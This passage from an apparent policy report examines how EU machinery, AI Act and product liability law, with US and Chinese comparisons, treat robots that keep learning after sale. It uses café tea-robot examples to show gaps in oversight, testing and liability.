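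The limit on tasks and movements is hard to set because, as Mahler points out, users often decide what a robot does and where it works. A new arm or a software update may also require wider limits. He expects technical standards to settle how the limits can change. Until they do, a manufacturer could define the task as broadly as "preparing and serving drinks", which would permit almost any new way of using a kettle that the robot might learn.

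The rule on settings could be much stricter. A literal reading would forbid most of the learning methods that researchers have tested on real robots, because nobody can prove that a change to billions of weights could never create a hazard. Regulators probably won't read it that way. Under the Machinery Regulation, if the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, the design must come as close as possible to meeting them. But this leaves manufacturers unsure how much learning the law permits.

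The duty to allow correction is also vague. Mahler takes it to mean that people must be able to interrupt or correct harmful actions. It could also cover restoring an earlier policy, since that is one way to make a robot safe again, but the text does not mention rollback. A manufacturer might argue that a stop button and a service technician are enough.

### Only learned safety functions need outside approval

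For most machinery, the manufacturer itself checks that the product meets the law. Some categories must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The Machinery Regulation puts self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure "safety functions" in this stricter group, whether they are safety components sold separately or systems built into a machine. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirmed that a notified body is obligatory for these systems.

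A safety function carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. Stopping a robot's arm when a hand comes near is a safety function, but pouring tea is not, even though a bad pour can scald someone.

Suppose a manufacturer sells two café robots that pour boiling water, and both retrain their pouring policy every night. The first has a fixed filter that stops it near hands, so it does not fall into the stricter group. The second has a filter that also learns, so a notified body must assess the filter. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), the notified body assesses only the embedded system in such a case, not the whole machine. No outsider has to examine the pouring policy of either robot.

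This arrangement sensibly gives manufacturers an incentive to keep their safety filters fixed, but it does not cover dangers that the filters miss, such as tea that is too hot.

The boundary also depends on how the manufacturer designs and describes the robot. If the risk assessment relies on the policy having learned to stop for hands, that behaviour looks like a safety function, and the policy might need outside assessment. The manufacturer could avoid that assessment by adding a simple sensor and relying on it instead. This would make the robot safer if the sensor works, but it means the same policy can fall inside or outside the stricter group depending on what else is in the machine.

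Even where a notified body is involved, its approval may last much longer than the version of the software it examined. A type-examination certificate, one form of approval, is valid for up to five years. If the filter updated itself weekly, it could go through about 260 versions in that time.

### What "self-evolving" means

The Machinery Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, and people disagree about whether a system has to learn after sale to qualify. According to the testing company Intertek (2025), the phrase might cover only systems that continue to learn after deployment, or it might also cover systems that adapted their parameters during training and then stopped. Intertek notes that the vast majority of AI systems in use stopped learning after training.

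Under the broad reading, a camera system that was trained in a laboratory to detect hands and has not changed since needs assessment by a notified body, because machine learning produced a safety function. The narrow reading excludes this system from the self-evolving category.

The wording fits the narrow reading better. The law refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to hazards that arise during its life as its behaviour evolves, and both would be odd descriptions of a frozen network. Mahler also takes the phrase to mean self-learning, and worries that learned behaviour may go beyond what the original risk assessment covered.

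The law's preamble supports the broad reading. Mahler notes that it justifies stricter rules by citing dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen network can be just as opaque as one that keeps learning, and it may fail to detect a hand in an oven glove if its training data included no oven gloves.

The narrow reading also works poorly for fleets of robots. If a central computer retrains the hand detector and sends the new version to every robot, no individual robot has changed its own behaviour, but the café's owner still gets one that behaves differently. It would make little sense for the legal category to depend on which computer did the training.

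The practical difference between the two readings may be smaller than it seems, because protective devices that detect people are also on a second list in the Machinery Regulation. According to the European Commission's minutes, manufacturers can assess products on that list without a notified body only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. If no suitable standard covers the AI, a separately sold detector needs a notified body under either reading.

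Official guidance should help, but it is late. The Commission published the first four chapters of its guide in October 2026, covering subjects such as cybersecurity and seat belts. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the group drafting the Commission's guide had not yet fully agreed on the text about AI-supported safety functions. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding, so a court could interpret the regulation differently.

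### What happened to the AI Act's rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals more directly with systems that keep learning. Among the systems it permits, it regulates those it classes as "high-risk" most strictly, and four of its rules are relevant to machines that change after they are sold.

- **Human oversight.** People must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely.
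- **Feedback loops.** Developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs shape what the system learns from later. For example, a café robot that rarely serves people in wheelchairs will collect few recordings of them, and so may remain bad at serving them.
- **Substantial modification.** A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, if the change affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.
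- **Changes fixed in advance.** If the provider specified a change at the original assessment and documented it, the change does not count as a substantial modification, even if the system makes it by learning after sale.

The last rule could suit a robot that adjusts its pouring speed within a tested range. It would be harder to apply to a VLA that retrains all its weights, because the manufacturer can describe the training procedure in advance but not the resulting policy. The oversight rule concerns a system's operation. It gives people a way to stop a bad pour but does not expressly let them refuse an update.

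In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. High-risk AI in machinery used to come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Now only a few articles of the AI Act apply to it directly, and these do not include the four rules above. The Commission must instead write equivalent health and safety requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

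| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its existing rules on self-evolving behaviour |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as certain biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in other regulated products, and the latest date for the new AI requirements in machinery law |

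A manufacturer could therefore sell learning robots for more than 18 months before the new requirements apply. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object to this delay. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver gets no warning, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

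Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* is more measured. It says the change aims to reorganise manufacturers' duties, not remove them, and that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The forklift would still be regulated in the meantime, because the Machinery Regulation will require records from software-based safety systems that evolve. Whether it requires records from a braking system that stopped learning before sale depends on the disputed phrase.

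The Digital Omnibus lists the articles that the Commission must reflect in machinery law, including those on human oversight, feedback loops, logs and the reporting of serious incidents. The list does not include the article that exempts changes fixed in advance. The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of substantial modification, which covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must also create or increase a risk that requires new guards or protective devices and a modified safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

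This definition fits the case of someone bolting a longer arm onto a robot, but it is unclear how it applies to a robot that teaches itself to pour from higher up. The manufacturer planned for the robot to learn but did not plan that particular change, and the remedy might be to restore the old control policy instead of adding a guard. A dangerous update could therefore fall outside the definition.

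The new requirements will also leave out many learning robots. Under the amended AI Act, an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, which might include a pouring policy. But Mahler explains that AI in machinery is high-risk on this route only if the law also requires a third-party assessment. That requirement again applies to learned safety functions, so a café robot with a fixed filter and an evolving policy would probably not qualify as high-risk.

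Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but few are available. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The AI Act already restricts how robots can learn from people's reactions, because it bans most systems that infer workers' emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A café robot could break this ban if it treated a waiter's annoyed expression as negative feedback on its pouring, but not if it learned from the waiter pressing a "too slow" button.

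### Approving a plan for future changes

US law lets medical device makers get changes approved in advance. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The company does not need to apply again for a later change that follows the plan, but it may need a new approval for one that goes beyond it.

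Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals if each new version detects at least as many tumours as the last on a fixed set of test scans. The company can quickly test each version on thousands of stored scans, and the software's output does not change those scans.

Testing a robot's policy is much slower, because each movement changes what the robot sees next. Showing that a tea robot fails dangerously in fewer than 1 in 1,000 pours takes about 3,000 trials, or 12.5 hours on 16 robots. If the fleet received a new policy every five minutes, it would have received

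12.5 × 60 ÷ 5 = 150

more versions by the time the test of the first one ended. Simulation would be quicker, but the regulator would have to trust the simulator.

A plan could still allow a robot to change within minutes if the manufacturer did the slow tests beforehand. The manufacturer might test a range of pouring speeds with different cups and with a dummy hand under the spout. The robot could then choose any speed in that range without another physical test, as long as its gripper and other parts were in a condition the tests covered. This would work for a few measurable settings, and perhaps for a small network with tightly limited outputs, but not for continuous retraining of a whole policy, because nobody could test every policy that might result.

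### Rules for vehicle software updates

Carmakers already send software to vehicles long after selling them. UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU and many other countries apply, requires the manufacturer to have an approved system for managing updates. The manufacturer must record which software each vehicle has, protect updates from tampering, and check whether each update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing the update. The manufacturer must also tell owners about the update. If installation fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or go into a safe state.

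These rules would be useful for a fleet of robots. They make the manufacturer responsible for knowing what software every machine is running, which the family with the toddler could not find out themselves. The authority also examines the company's process instead of every release, so frequent updates need not overwhelm it.

But the rules are written for updates that a company prepares, checks and then sends out. A robot that learns by itself in a café changes without such an update. A fleet that gets new policies from a central computer does receive updates, but the manufacturer would have to decide within minutes whether each one affected safety. Telling owners about every version would also be pointless if it meant sending them 12 messages an hour. The requirement to recover from a failed installation doesn't protect against a dangerous policy that installs correctly.

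Both models could fit robots that learn continuously but receive updates in batches, like those trained with RECAP. The robots could collect experience all week, and the manufacturer could test one candidate update against an approved plan at the weekend. Updates would be slower than in Learning While Deploying, except for changes within limits tested in advance.

### Robots in the United States and China

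The United States does not appear to have a federal law on self-evolving machinery. The federal workplace safety agency has no standard specifically for robots and relies largely on employers' general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall once a consumer product proves dangerous, but it does not generally approve products before sale. A company could therefore sell a tea robot that retrains itself every night without showing a federal regulator how it tests the updates. The company could still be sued under state law if the robot hurt someone.

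China's new national standards for humanoids do not set up a system for approving what a robot learns. Chinese rules for cars go further. A mandatory national standard, GB 44496-2024, sets requirements for vehicle software updates, and in 2025 regulators told carmakers to file updates with the authorities before releasing them. Extending that filing requirement to household robots would give regulators a list of updates, but not necessarily the staff or equipment to test them.

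### Who pays for behaviour learned after sale

Safety law is mostly meant to prevent injuries, while liability law determines who pays for them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if the injured person does not prove negligence. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product.

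Under the older rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. The maker of a robot that learned to pour dangerously a year after sale could have used this defence. The new directive removes the defence when the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control. Its preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm the behaviour causes.

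If the café's robot scalds a customer after learning from corrections at another café, the customer can claim against the manufacturer without finding out whose corrections caused the problem. The case is less clear if the robot learned only from its own café's staff and had no contact with the manufacturer. The customer could argue that the design was defective from the start because it let staff teach the robot something so dangerous. The manufacturer might reply that the staff ignored its instructions, but another party's contribution to the accident does not normally reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person.

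The customer must still show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the burn. The records that the Machinery Regulation requires are only for proving compliance to a national authority, and the regulation gives her no right to them. Under the directive, however, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once her claim is plausible. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the robot was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court can also presume that the robot was defective or that the defect caused the burn if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and her case is likely to be right.

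This gives manufacturers a reason to keep better records than safety law requires, and to be careful about what their robots can learn. This incentive is weaker for harms that nobody traces to the robot, or that are too small to be worth a lawsuit. If an update makes 10,000 robots spill slightly more hot water, most of the people who get minor burns will probably never file a claim.
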